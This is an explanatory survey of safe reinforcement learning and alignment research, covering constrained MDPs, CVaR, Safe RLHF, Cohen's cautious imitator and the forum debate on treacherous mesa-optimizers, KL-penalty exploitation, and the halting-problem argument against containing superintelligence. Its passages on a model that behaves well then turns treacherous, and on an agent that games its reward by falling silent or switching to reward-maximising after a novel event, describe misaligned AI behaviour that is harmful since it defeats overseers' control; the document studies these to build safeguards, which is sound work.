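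Suppose a delivery robot chooses once between two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but has a 0.1 chance of breaking the parcel, which incurs a cost of 1. The slow route earns 6 and never breaks it. The limit d on expected cost is 0.04. Always going fast has an expected cost of 0.1, which is too high, and always going slow earns only 6. If the robot goes fast with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 0.1p. The limit allows p to be at most 0.4, so the best policy is to go fast 40% of the time, for an expected reward of 7.6.

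To find such policies in larger problems, researchers usually turn the limit into a price. They subtract from the reward a penalty of λ for each unit of cost above d, which gives the Lagrangian

L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(0.1p − 0.04)

The right penalty here, known as the Lagrange multiplier, is 40. With that penalty, the fast route is worth 10 − 40 × 0.1 = 6, the same as the slow one, so the robot loses nothing by mixing them. The multiplier also measures how much the robot would gain from a looser limit. Raising d from 0.04 to 0.05 would let it take the fast route half the time and earn 8, a gain of 0.4, or 40 per unit of d.

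A learning algorithm has to find the value λ = 40. It raises λ whenever the cost is above the limit and lowers λ whenever the cost is below. While λ is under 40, the robot goes fast and its cost is 0.06 above the limit. While λ is over 40, it goes slow and its cost is 0.04 below. The rises and falls in λ balance out when the robot goes fast 40% of the time. The average cost over training then meets the limit, but the robot still breaks the limit during part of training.

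García and Fernández list three drawbacks of constrained criteria. The threshold is hard to choose, the constraint doesn't prevent fatal mistakes in the short term, and in most risky tasks, limits on the return or its variance don't capture what is dangerous. Discounting worsens the second problem when it applies to costs as well as rewards. A disaster with a cost of 100 that happens fifty steps from now adds only about 0.5 to the expected discounted cost when γ is 0.9.

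### What an average hides

A limit on expected cost also treats very different risks as equal. Suppose one machine does damage of 1 every time it runs, while another does no damage in 99 runs out of 100 and damage of 100 in the remaining run. Both have an expected cost of 1 per run. Anyone who prefers the first machine needs a separate measure of the bad runs.

The older of two such measures, value at risk, is the cost that a run stays within with probability α:

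VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α

With α at 0.95, the first machine has a value at risk of 1 and the second has 0, because the second does nothing at all in more than 95% of its runs. The measure makes the dangerous machine look *better*. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corrects this by averaging over the worst 5% of runs. The first machine scores 1. For the second, a fifth of the worst 5% are disasters, so it scores 20. The formal definition is

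CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

and the ν that achieves the minimum is the value at risk. For the second machine ν is 0, the expected excess over it is 1, and 1 / 0.05 = 20.

The 2015 survey knew of only one learning algorithm that used CVaR, and its designers had shown it to work only in a problem with 14 states. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, supplied algorithms for larger problems. They minimise an ordinary expected cost while keeping the CVaR of a second cost below a limit β. The basic algorithm repeats four steps:

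1. Run the current policy many times and record the costs of each run.
2. Move ν towards the level that only the worst 5% of runs exceed.
3. Adjust the policy to lower the ordinary cost plus a penalty for the runs beyond ν.
4. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is above β, and lower it if not.

The adjustments shrink over time at different rates, so that ν settles fastest and λ slowest. Chow and colleagues can therefore analyse each one while treating the slower ones as fixed. They prove that the policy converges, with probability 1, to a locally optimal one, meaning that no small change would improve it without breaking the limit. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, runs that end within a fixed number of steps, and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit. It covers only the policy reached after unlimited training and does not bound the number of disasters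 during training.

Their first test simulated a buyer who has up to 20 steps to accept a price that keeps doubling or halving at random. They set β at 3 and compared results under no limit, the CVaR limit, and a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a cost of 3 or more at 5%. They also tried a second kind of algorithm, actor-critic, which learns a running estimate of future costs and can update the policy before a run ends.

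| | Basic algorithm: mean cost | Basic: worst 5% | Actor-critic: mean cost | Actor-critic: worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.177 | 4.464 | 1.113 | 3.331 |
| CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 | 1.343 | 2.208 |
| Chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.058 | 1.817 | 4.006 |

Under the CVaR limit, the basic algorithm cut the average cost of the worst 5% of runs to 2, further than the limit of 3 required, and the mean cost rose by 70%. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the local optimum and point out that mixing the cautious policy with the original one would do better, as with the robot that goes fast 40% of the time. When the actor-critic algorithm was run with the chance constraint, the cost that 95% of runs stay within fell from 3.220 to 2.300, as intended, but the average of the worst 5% rose, because a chance constraint doesn't limit how bad the worst runs can be.

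In the other test, the method chose advertisements for visitors to a large company's website, and the "disaster" was a visitor who hardly ever clicks. The method can be used whatever the cost represents, but it needs a lot of data. The buyer experiment used 500,000 sampled runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not with a real helicopter.

### Several robots at once

AIJ's main paper in this area, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues, 2023), extends the constrained MDP to robots that share a reward but each have their own costs and limits. Robots that are safe individually can still be dangerous together. The article's preprint, *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), gives the example of two cars that each decide to cross a junction without knowing about the other.

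Their algorithm updates the robots in turn, and each update takes account of the changes just made to the earlier robots. Each robot's new policy must also stay close to its previous one, which limits how far any robot's costs can rise. They prove that after every update the team's expected reward is at least as high as before and every robot's expected cost is within its limit. This guarantee is much stronger than Chow's because it holds during training.

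The price is very small steps. The bound on each cost includes a penalty for changing any robot's policy, multiplied by

4γM / (1 − γ)²

where M is the most that a single action can change the expected cost. With γ at 0.99, this comes to 39,600 times M. The proof also requires a comparison of the old and new policies in every state, which is usually impossible, so Gu and colleagues run two approximate versions instead. They report that these keep to the limits well on three sets of simulated robot tasks. But as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out, sampling errors and approximations mean that the practical version doesn't guarantee safety on every run. Even the exact theorem only limits an average.

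Robot builders often want no collisions at all, which corresponds to a cost limit of d = 0. Zhang, So and colleagues report in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that algorithms for constrained MDPs train unstably in that case. This may be because of the rule for updating λ. If costs are never negative, they can never be below a limit of zero, so λ can rise but never fall. Chow's proof also requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and no such policy exists in this case.

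### Stating the cost

Nearly all of this work assumes that the cost is given as part of the problem. Gu and colleagues describe the environment as emitting costs alongside rewards, and Chow and colleagues start with a cost function. This is reasonable for many engineering tasks, where people agree on what to avoid, such as a helicopter crash. The survey also describes a system that New York State's tax department used to plan debt collection, whose constraints came from the law, business rules and the number of staff.

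Alignment researchers are more interested in systems that do many kinds of work in places their designers didn't foresee, where the list of possible harms has no obvious end. A harm that is missing from the cost function doesn't count against the agent. If the designers of the delivery robot forget about broken parcels, the fast route has a measured cost of 0, so the robot takes it every time and no safety problem is recorded. This is Russell's warning about getting exactly what you ask for, applied to costs, and alignment researchers find the same difficulty in reward functions. A proof that the agent respects the constraint doesn't help if the constraint is wrong, so alignment researchers see specifying the right constraint as the hard problem, and safe reinforcement learning as a way to satisfy the constraint once that is done.

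Writing a cost function should still be easier than writing a complete reward function, because it only has to identify what is unacceptable, without ranking everything else. A firm limit also stops the agent from accepting a little more harm for a lot more reward, which a single combined score allows. But cost functions and limits only help with harms that someone anticipated.

García and Fernández write that it "seems difficult to find an optimization objective which correctly models our intuition" about risk, and they want measures that carry over from one task to another. They prefer to measure distance from familiar states, while Moldovan and Abbeel require that the agent be able to return to where it started. Neither approach needs a list of harms, but they are not full substitutes for one, because a robot can do harm in a room it knows well and many useful actions, such as posting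 a letter, are irreversible.

### From robots to language models

Another option is to learn the cost from people. Language-model developers already learned rewards this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its score becomes the reward. However, this single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict.

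*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so a worker asked to pick the "better" answer has to choose between the two qualities. Dai and colleagues asked workers to rank the answers separately for each quality, and to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

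They wanted the language model to earn as much reward as possible while C stayed at or below zero for *every* answer. They credit this objective to a 2017 paper by Chow and others, almost certainly the JMLR paper, whose volume carries that year. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every answer, they settled for a limit on the average, E[C] + d ≤ 0, and adjusted λ during training as in the robot example. (Here a larger d makes the limit stricter.)

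The compromise drops the part of Chow's work that dealt with rare disasters. It may be weaker than an ordinary cost limit, because harmless answers have negative costs and can offset a harmful one. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49 and the model passes with d set to 0. The worst five answers average 9.2, so the model would fail a CVaR limit of zero.

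Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds this way. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added these to the training set. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of such separate judgements, also reports that costs on hostile prompts fell after training. A learned cost model produced these costs, so they can't reveal harms that the model fails to detect.

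Most later papers try to strengthen the limit or simplify the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. A 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, partly returning to Chow's concern with the worst cases. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts the limit to a simpler kind of training, in which the model learns directly from the comparisons. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that handle images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model is writing its answer, without retraining the model.

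Learning the cost is progress on the problem of stating it, because workers can recognise a harmful answer that nobody could have described in advance. But people still chose the 14 categories, and a guarantee about the cost model's scores limits harm only to the extent that those scores measure it accurately. The approach also relies on workers recognising harm by reading an answer, which is plausible for instructions on committing a crime but much less so for a long piece of code with a subtle flaw.

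### The field in 2026

In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) judged that research on safe learning algorithms was still at an early stage, although engineers had worked on safe control for much longer. Four years later, the field has a settled core. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on safe reinforcement learning that starts from constrained MDPs and Lagrange multipliers and includes a section on when not to use them.

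The same chapter covers tools that constrain individual decisions rather than average cost. A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. A control barrier function does something similar for continuous movement. Its value stays positive while the system is safe, and the controller rejects any movement that would make it fall too fast towards zero. Unlike a limit on expected cost, these tools can prevent accidents during training, but they need an accurate enough model of what each action will do, which is easier to get for a drone than for a chatbot.

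Researchers still cite the 2015 survey and Chow's paper. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on agents that adapt to a new task from the history in their context without further training, cites the survey. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), on learning without any unsafe exploration, cites Chow's paper, as does *CSPO* (2026), which introduces an algorithm for constrained problems. *CSPO* also cites OmniSafe, a software toolkit for safe reinforcement learning described in a six-page JMLR paper from 2024.

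## Imitation learning with a safety guarantee in JMLR

Constrained reinforcement learning only limits harms that somebody has put into the cost function. Imitation learning doesn't require anyone to specify the harms, because a program that copies a careful person well enough should avoid whatever that person avoids. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues prove that a program can copy a person this well, and they assume almost nothing about the world it acts in. However, the numerical bounds in their guarantee are too weak to rely on in practice.

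### A world that never resets

In imitation learning, a program (the imitator) learns to copy a person or another program (the demonstrator). If the imitator learns only from recordings, its first mistake can put it in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose it errs with probability ε per step in situations that the demonstrator would visit. Over T steps, the standard guarantee limits the expected number of errors to T²ε rather than Tε, because an early error can lead to errors at every later step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 30, the limit is 0.9 errors instead of 0.03.

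Earlier theorists improved on this by letting the imitator practise over many episodes, each with a fresh start. Cohen and colleagues point out that a driving program can learn this way if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. Accurate simulation would also help, but is often unavailable. Their example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client or simulate everything clients might want.

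They therefore drop the fresh starts. The world runs only once, and the behavior of both the world and the demonstrator may depend on everything that has happened so far. In exchange, training never ends, so at any step the imitator can ask the demonstrator to choose the action, and it learns from that choice.

### How the imitator chooses

The imitator begins with a set of demonstrator models, each of which gives a probability for every action after every possible history. The set can be infinite, as long as someone could list its members one by one. For instance, it could contain every computer program that runs fast enough. Each model has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1.

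Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The imitator's own actions don't change the weights, because those actions aren't evidence about the demonstrator.

Next it ranks the models by weight and keeps the leading ones. The model in nth place stays if

wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

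where α is a small number that the designers choose. Suppose there are four models with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The second model needs at least 0.09 and stays. The third needs 0.098 and drops out, along with the fourth. Lowering α to 0.05 would bring the third back, so a smaller α makes the imitator more cautious.

The imitator then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. Suppose two models remain. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the models agreed completely, no probability would be left over and it would never ask.

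The minimum matters most for actions that the demonstrator would never take. As long as the true model is among those kept, it assigns such an action zero probability, so the minimum is zero whatever probabilities the other models assign.

The imitator doesn't match the demonstrator exactly, though. If the second model is the true one, the total probability of A, including the times when the demonstrator chooses it, is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, compared with 0.6 for the demonstrator alone. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. These factors multiply from step to step, so the imitator has to ask less and less often to keep events close to what they would have been under the demonstrator.

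### The five theorems

Write w for the prior weight of the true demonstrator model, |A| for the number of possible actions, and

s = |A| (24/w + 12) / α³

Cohen and colleagues prove the following.

1. Cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time. The expected total is at most s. The imitator may go on asking for ever, but it must do so less and less often. A probability that falls as 1/√t would satisfy the theorem, and one that stays at 1% would not.
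2. The true model stays among the kept models for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The other three theorems cover only the case in which it does.
3. The gap between the imitator's own action probabilities and the demonstrator's shrinks towards zero. The sum of the cubed gaps has an expected value of at most s / (1 − α/w).
4. The KL divergence between the two courses of events grows no faster than t^(2/3), where t is the number of steps. KL divergence measures how much evidence an observer of the imitator would gather, on average, that the demonstrator was not in charge. Since t^(2/3) grows more slowly than t, the evidence per step goes to zero.
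5. Events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator.

The last two also require the world to respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it. For example, if clients resent emails from a machine, perfectly copying a person's emails won't reproduce that person's results.

For the fifth theorem, let B be any bad event within the first t steps and p its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that B happens under the imitator while the true model is still among those kept is at most

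t²s / [ log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)) ]³

The bound falls to zero as p does. It holds even if nobody has told the imitator what B is or thought of B at all. Earlier guarantees assumed a limit on how bad a single mistake could be. Cohen and colleagues object that people keep devastating events very rare for good reason, and that a rise in probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

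### The restaurant experiment

The paper's only experiment is a toy problem. A travel agent has three clients. Whenever one of them needs a restaurant, the agent sends a colleague four yes-or-no answers about whether it should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. The agent says yes to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Three clients and four questions make twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, demonstrator models.

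A client quits once the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits at the first restaurant without one.

With α at 10⁻¹⁴, Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator 20 times for 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps each. It queried the travel agent for help 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client ever quit. These queries took up 1.5% of all steps, but on five steps out of eight no client needs anything and every model predicts the same action, doing nothing. The queries were about 4% of the roughly 12,300 real recommendations, so the imitator would still save the travel agent most of the work.

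In one run, after 1,000 steps, the models that the imitator had kept assigned probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44 to one set of answers for the second client. The imitator's caution meant that it chose that set with the lowest of these probabilities, 0.11.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The imitator did much better in the experiment than the theorems guarantee. With the experiment's values, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the first theorem allows the imitator to ask at every step. The fifth theorem's bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of less than about 10 to the power of −27 quintillion.

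The bound is hardly better in the simplest case, with two actions, two equally likely models, α at 0.005 and a single step. The theorem still guarantees nothing unless the bad event's probability is below about 10⁻⁴²⁸. Yet in a single step the imitator can at most double the probability of any event, since 1 + θ is never more than 2. The bound is therefore loose largely because of the proof, not the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate", say they found only a roundabout route to a bound, and don't know whether a better one exists.

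The result is still strong for events that the demonstrator would *never* cause. For these events p is zero, so the imitator never causes them either, unless the true model drops out of the kept set. The chance of that is at most α/w, or about five in a billion in the experiment.

However, s grows with the cube of 1/α, and α has to be well below w for the second theorem to guarantee much. As a result, s grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. If a model's prior weight halves with each extra bit in its program, as is common in this kind of theory, one more bit in the description of the demonstrator multiplies s by 16. Cohen and colleagues suggest beginning with a long stretch in which the demonstrator makes every choice. This would eliminate most of the wrong models and leave the true one with a much larger weight, unless many models behave almost identically at first.

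The designers also have to choose α without knowing w, because knowing w would mean knowing the demonstrator's policy. The paper has no general advice on how to choose α.

The most doubtful assumption is realizability, which here means that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly. No program is likely to match a person exactly, and Cohen and colleagues admit the assumption is often unrealistic. They think it plausible that if the closest model rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they haven't proved it.

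Finally, computing time is a limitation. The restaurant imitator can handle half a million models because the twelve probabilities are independent, so it can track each one separately. Nobody can do the same for all fast programs, and although a computer could carry out that calculation in principle, it could not finish in a reasonable time.

### The debate on the Alignment Forum

In February 2021, four months before submitting the paper to JMLR, Cohen announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) described the result as a limit on what "mesa-optimizers" could accomplish, a term the JMLR abstract doesn't use.

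Training searches for a model that does well on the training data, and it might find one that has goals of its own and behaves well only until it can safely stop. Alignment researchers call such a model a mesa-optimizer and its change of behaviour a treacherous turn. Preventing this is part of the inner alignment problem. In Cohen's setting, a treacherous model might predict the human demonstrator's choices perfectly for years and then, at a critical moment, predict a disastrous action. An imitator that followed its single best model would take that action. Cohen's imitator would ask the demonstrator instead, because the true model would predict a different action, and the answer would count as evidence against the treacherous model.

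Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the learner a perfect Bayesian, one that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Rohin Shah answered that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which could still select a treacherous model. Hubinger withdrew the objection but kept a narrower one. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a single network, so there is no ranked list of rival models to compare. Training several networks may not help much, because networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes.

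Cohen thought that any search good enough to produce general intelligence would have to consider very different hypotheses. Hubinger pointed to evolution, which produced intelligent predictors without being one itself. When Vlad Mikulik also brought up shared mistakes, Cohen claimed to have solved the problem only "in theory (i.e. for idealized Bayesian reasoning)". That describes the result fairly and is more modest than the post's title.

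Paul Christiano objected that even an ideal Bayesian imitator might have to ask too many questions. Suppose there are N models, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. Each false model predicts correctly except where it turns treacherous, and together the false models' predictions leave no decision that the imitator can safely make without asking, so it has to ask all N times. If the models are equally likely at the start, the true model's prior probability w is 1/N, and the number of questions grows as 1/w. Christiano estimated that w for a human demonstrator is probably less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

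Cohen agreed that the guarantee could be no better than this, but called the scenario "pretty preposterous". Most wrong models are bad at predicting people, and a few observations would eliminate them in large batches. After that, the number of questions depends on the weight of the treacherous models relative to the true one. Vanessa Kosoy made this precise by sketching an algorithm for a simplified case. If the treacherous models have a total weight of at most ε and the true model has at least δ, the number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano accepted the sketch for demonstrators whose behaviour involves no chance.

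The two then disagreed about the size of that ratio. Cohen expected a treacherous model to be more complicated than an honest one, since it must predict what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to betray. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program might search for other programs and find a good predictor that would take far longer to write out directly. If the honest model needs even 100 more bits than a treacherous one, which wouldn't be surprising for models a trillion bits long, the ratio could reach 2¹⁰⁰ and the imitator would never stop asking. Neither persuaded the other, and the JMLR paper doesn't settle the question, because its theorems hold for any prior weights and so don't determine which kind of model has more weight.

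Koen Holtman constructed a case in which the imitator fails, reported in full in the thread of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. There are ten billion equally likely models, and all but the true one output an action that kills the demonstrator at the same moment. With α at 10⁻⁴, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, almost certainly not including the true one, and they all agree on the fatal action. The demonstrator can't answer any later questions, and the imitator interprets this as the demonstrator choosing to do nothing. The models that survive are therefore those in which the demonstrator had intended to die all along.

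This doesn't contradict the second theorem, which gives no guarantee when α is larger than w. Holtman noticed that an α below one in ten billion would keep every model and prevent the killing, and agreed that Cohen's approach provably solves the problem under that condition, for some meanings of "inner alignment". The example is still useful because it shows how badly guessing α too high can end, with an imitator that looks perfectly reliable until the turn.

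Adam Shimi worried more about competition. An imitator can't do much better than the person it copies, so if other methods can produce superhuman systems, developers will have a strong incentive to use those. One proposed way around this limit is to have an imitator copy a person who works with many copies of the previous imitator, and to repeat the process. Shimi pointed out that small errors could add up over the rounds. Cohen thought the guarantees would carry over from round to round but agreed they would weaken. Shimi also thought it was bad policy to present research as solving a major problem when it does so only in a very limited setting.

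### Pessimistic agents and penalties

Some of Cohen's other work tries to exceed the demonstrator's skill. The idea of taking a minimum over models came from one such attempt, the pessimistic agent, a reinforcement learner introduced in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). Its models describe the world rather than a demonstrator. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. Heger's algorithm also prepared for the worst, but it counted every bad outcome it had ever met, however rare. The pessimistic agent averages over chance outcomes within each model and assumes the worst only about which model is correct.

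Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor act, especially when the mentor seems likely to earn more. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event.

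When developers train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, they usually start from a base model that has learned to imitate human text, and they penalise the chatbot for moving too far from it, as measured by KL divergence. In a later paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty can fail when the base model is a good Bayesian imitator.

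Suppose people would never take some action, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that takes the action receives a penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the penalty were measured against the people themselves, it would be infinite. The agent can therefore exploit the imitator's uncertainty to take an action that people never would.

Their main theorem shows how small the penalty for this can be. For every model of the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until an event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second model's program is only slightly longer, so the imitator has to give it a meaningful share of the first one's weight. If the program is 20 bits longer, the share is about one in a million. An agent that waits for the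 event and then switches to maximising reward incurs a single penalty of roughly 20 bits (14 in the units above) over its whole lifetime. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

To see whether anything similar occurs in practice, they trained an agent on top of the open language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward model scored as neutral, worth half the maximum. The first few silences used most of the budget, and after them Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence. GPT-3.5 judged the original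 Mixtral's teaching better than the trained agent's 89% of the time with the larger budget and 85% with the smaller.

The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that an agent can use a small budget to switch to a simple, inhuman pattern, and then follow the pattern with almost no additional budget. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not show that the best-rewarded behaviour tends to be simple, which is also necessary for the theory.

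Their remedy is to use the imitator from JMLR. As long as the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The penalty for departing from the imitator is therefore at least as large as the penalty for departing from the demonstrator, and it is infinite for anything the demonstrator would never do. They summarise the change as a move from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent can still outperform the demonstrator by choosing the best action the demonstrator might take, though it will sometimes have to stop and ask. They couldn't test the idea, because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computation. They think a group of networks that vote might be a start, but are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

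Cohen has also defended imitation without these precautions. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), an article in AI Magazine, argues that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction and responds to six arguments to the contrary. One comes from Christiano and another from Hubinger and others, so the article continues the forum debate in print. Its claim is about pure imitators, and the 2024 result is a reason not to extend it to chatbots trained further with rewards.

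The newest design, in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), is simpler. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a new plan and much to lose. Suppose L is 100 and a familiar plan is worth 0.8. A new plan that seems 99% likely to earn 1 and 1% likely to earn −100 is worth −0.01, so the agent stays with the familiar one. If even its best plan looks worse than −1, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over occasionally, at random, so that the agent can learn from them.

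Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to match or beat its best mentor at nearly all steps, and they give a rate, which the 2020 paper did not. The safety guarantee is that the agent's own planning never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. Mentors only need to know a safe action, not to recognise every dangerous one. But the guarantee does not cover harms that take a long program to describe, and the agent depends on its mentors for a long time. In the proof's schedule, mentors take over with probability t^(−1/3) at step t and stay in control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, they would still be choosing about 70% of the actions around the millionth step, and about a quarter around the billionth.

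## A JAIR paper arguing that superintelligence cannot be contained

Cohen and colleagues proved their guarantee for one imitator, which they had designed with a proof in mind. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that no single procedure could check every machine for safety, and conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The proof is correct and takes less than a page, but the conclusion needs further assumptions, which are much easier to dispute.

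JAIR published the paper in January 2021, in its AI and Society track. The first half reviews Bostrom's list of ways to control a superintelligence, such as cutting it off from the world, shutting it down automatically if it becomes dangerous, and programming it with ethical principles. The mathematical part relies on a much older result about computers.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program can show that it finishes but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year may stop the next day. Even for short programs, the answer can be hard to find. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only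 if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves the halting problem for every program. Suppose a program H always finished and correctly reported whether any given program stops on a given input. Anyone could then write a program G that takes the code of a program P and runs H to check whether P stops when given its own code as input. G loops for ever if H reports that P stops, and stops if H reports that P runs for ever. When G is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H can't exist.

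### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one whose program R takes the state of the world D as input and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). To contain the machine, a control procedure must block R(D) if it would harm humans and allow it otherwise. The procedure therefore needs a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly returns true or false.

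Suppose that function exists. Take any program T and input I, and build a program called HaltHarm with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step is pure computation, which the paper assumes can't hurt anyone. The second step harms people, but it begins only when T stops on I. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T stops on I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such function can exist. With the Goldbach search as T, for example, the checker would have to settle the conjecture before it could approve or reject the program.

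The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, so the result applies equally to phone apps, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps every day without disaster. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that we can count on the same "practical safety" with a superintelligence, but admit that computability theory can't answer that question.

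To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, they assume that, because the machine and the world are so complex, R must be able to simulate any other program and its language must contain at least one operation that harms humans. From this they conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper also claims that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The argument uses a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice. According to the paper, any property that some programs have and others don't is undecidable under this theorem, and "display superintelligence" is such a property.

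That statement of the theorem is too broad, because Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for which input. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives a simple counterexample using Turing machines, the abstract computers mathematicians usually use to state such results. Some Turing machines have exactly n internal states and others don't, and anyone can tell which by counting the states. Speed also falls outside the theorem. Two programs might choose identical chess moves, one in a second and the other in a billion years, and most people would call only the first a good player. If intelligence depends partly on speed or memory, Rice's theorem doesn't make it undecidable, though it might be undecidable for some other reason.

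Harm fits Rice's theorem better. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that safety depends on what a system does rather than on its source code, and the theorem covers properties of that kind. The HaltHarm proof doesn't use Rice's theorem anyway, so Fox's objection doesn't apply to it.

Even if no algorithm could decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, that would be a poor reason to expect a superintelligence to go unnoticed. People judge a machine's ability by testing that machine, which is how they recognised strong chess programs without a general procedure for doing so.

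### Every program and one program

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied the following month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safe superintelligence impossible. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Engineers have even used formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, on an operating system.

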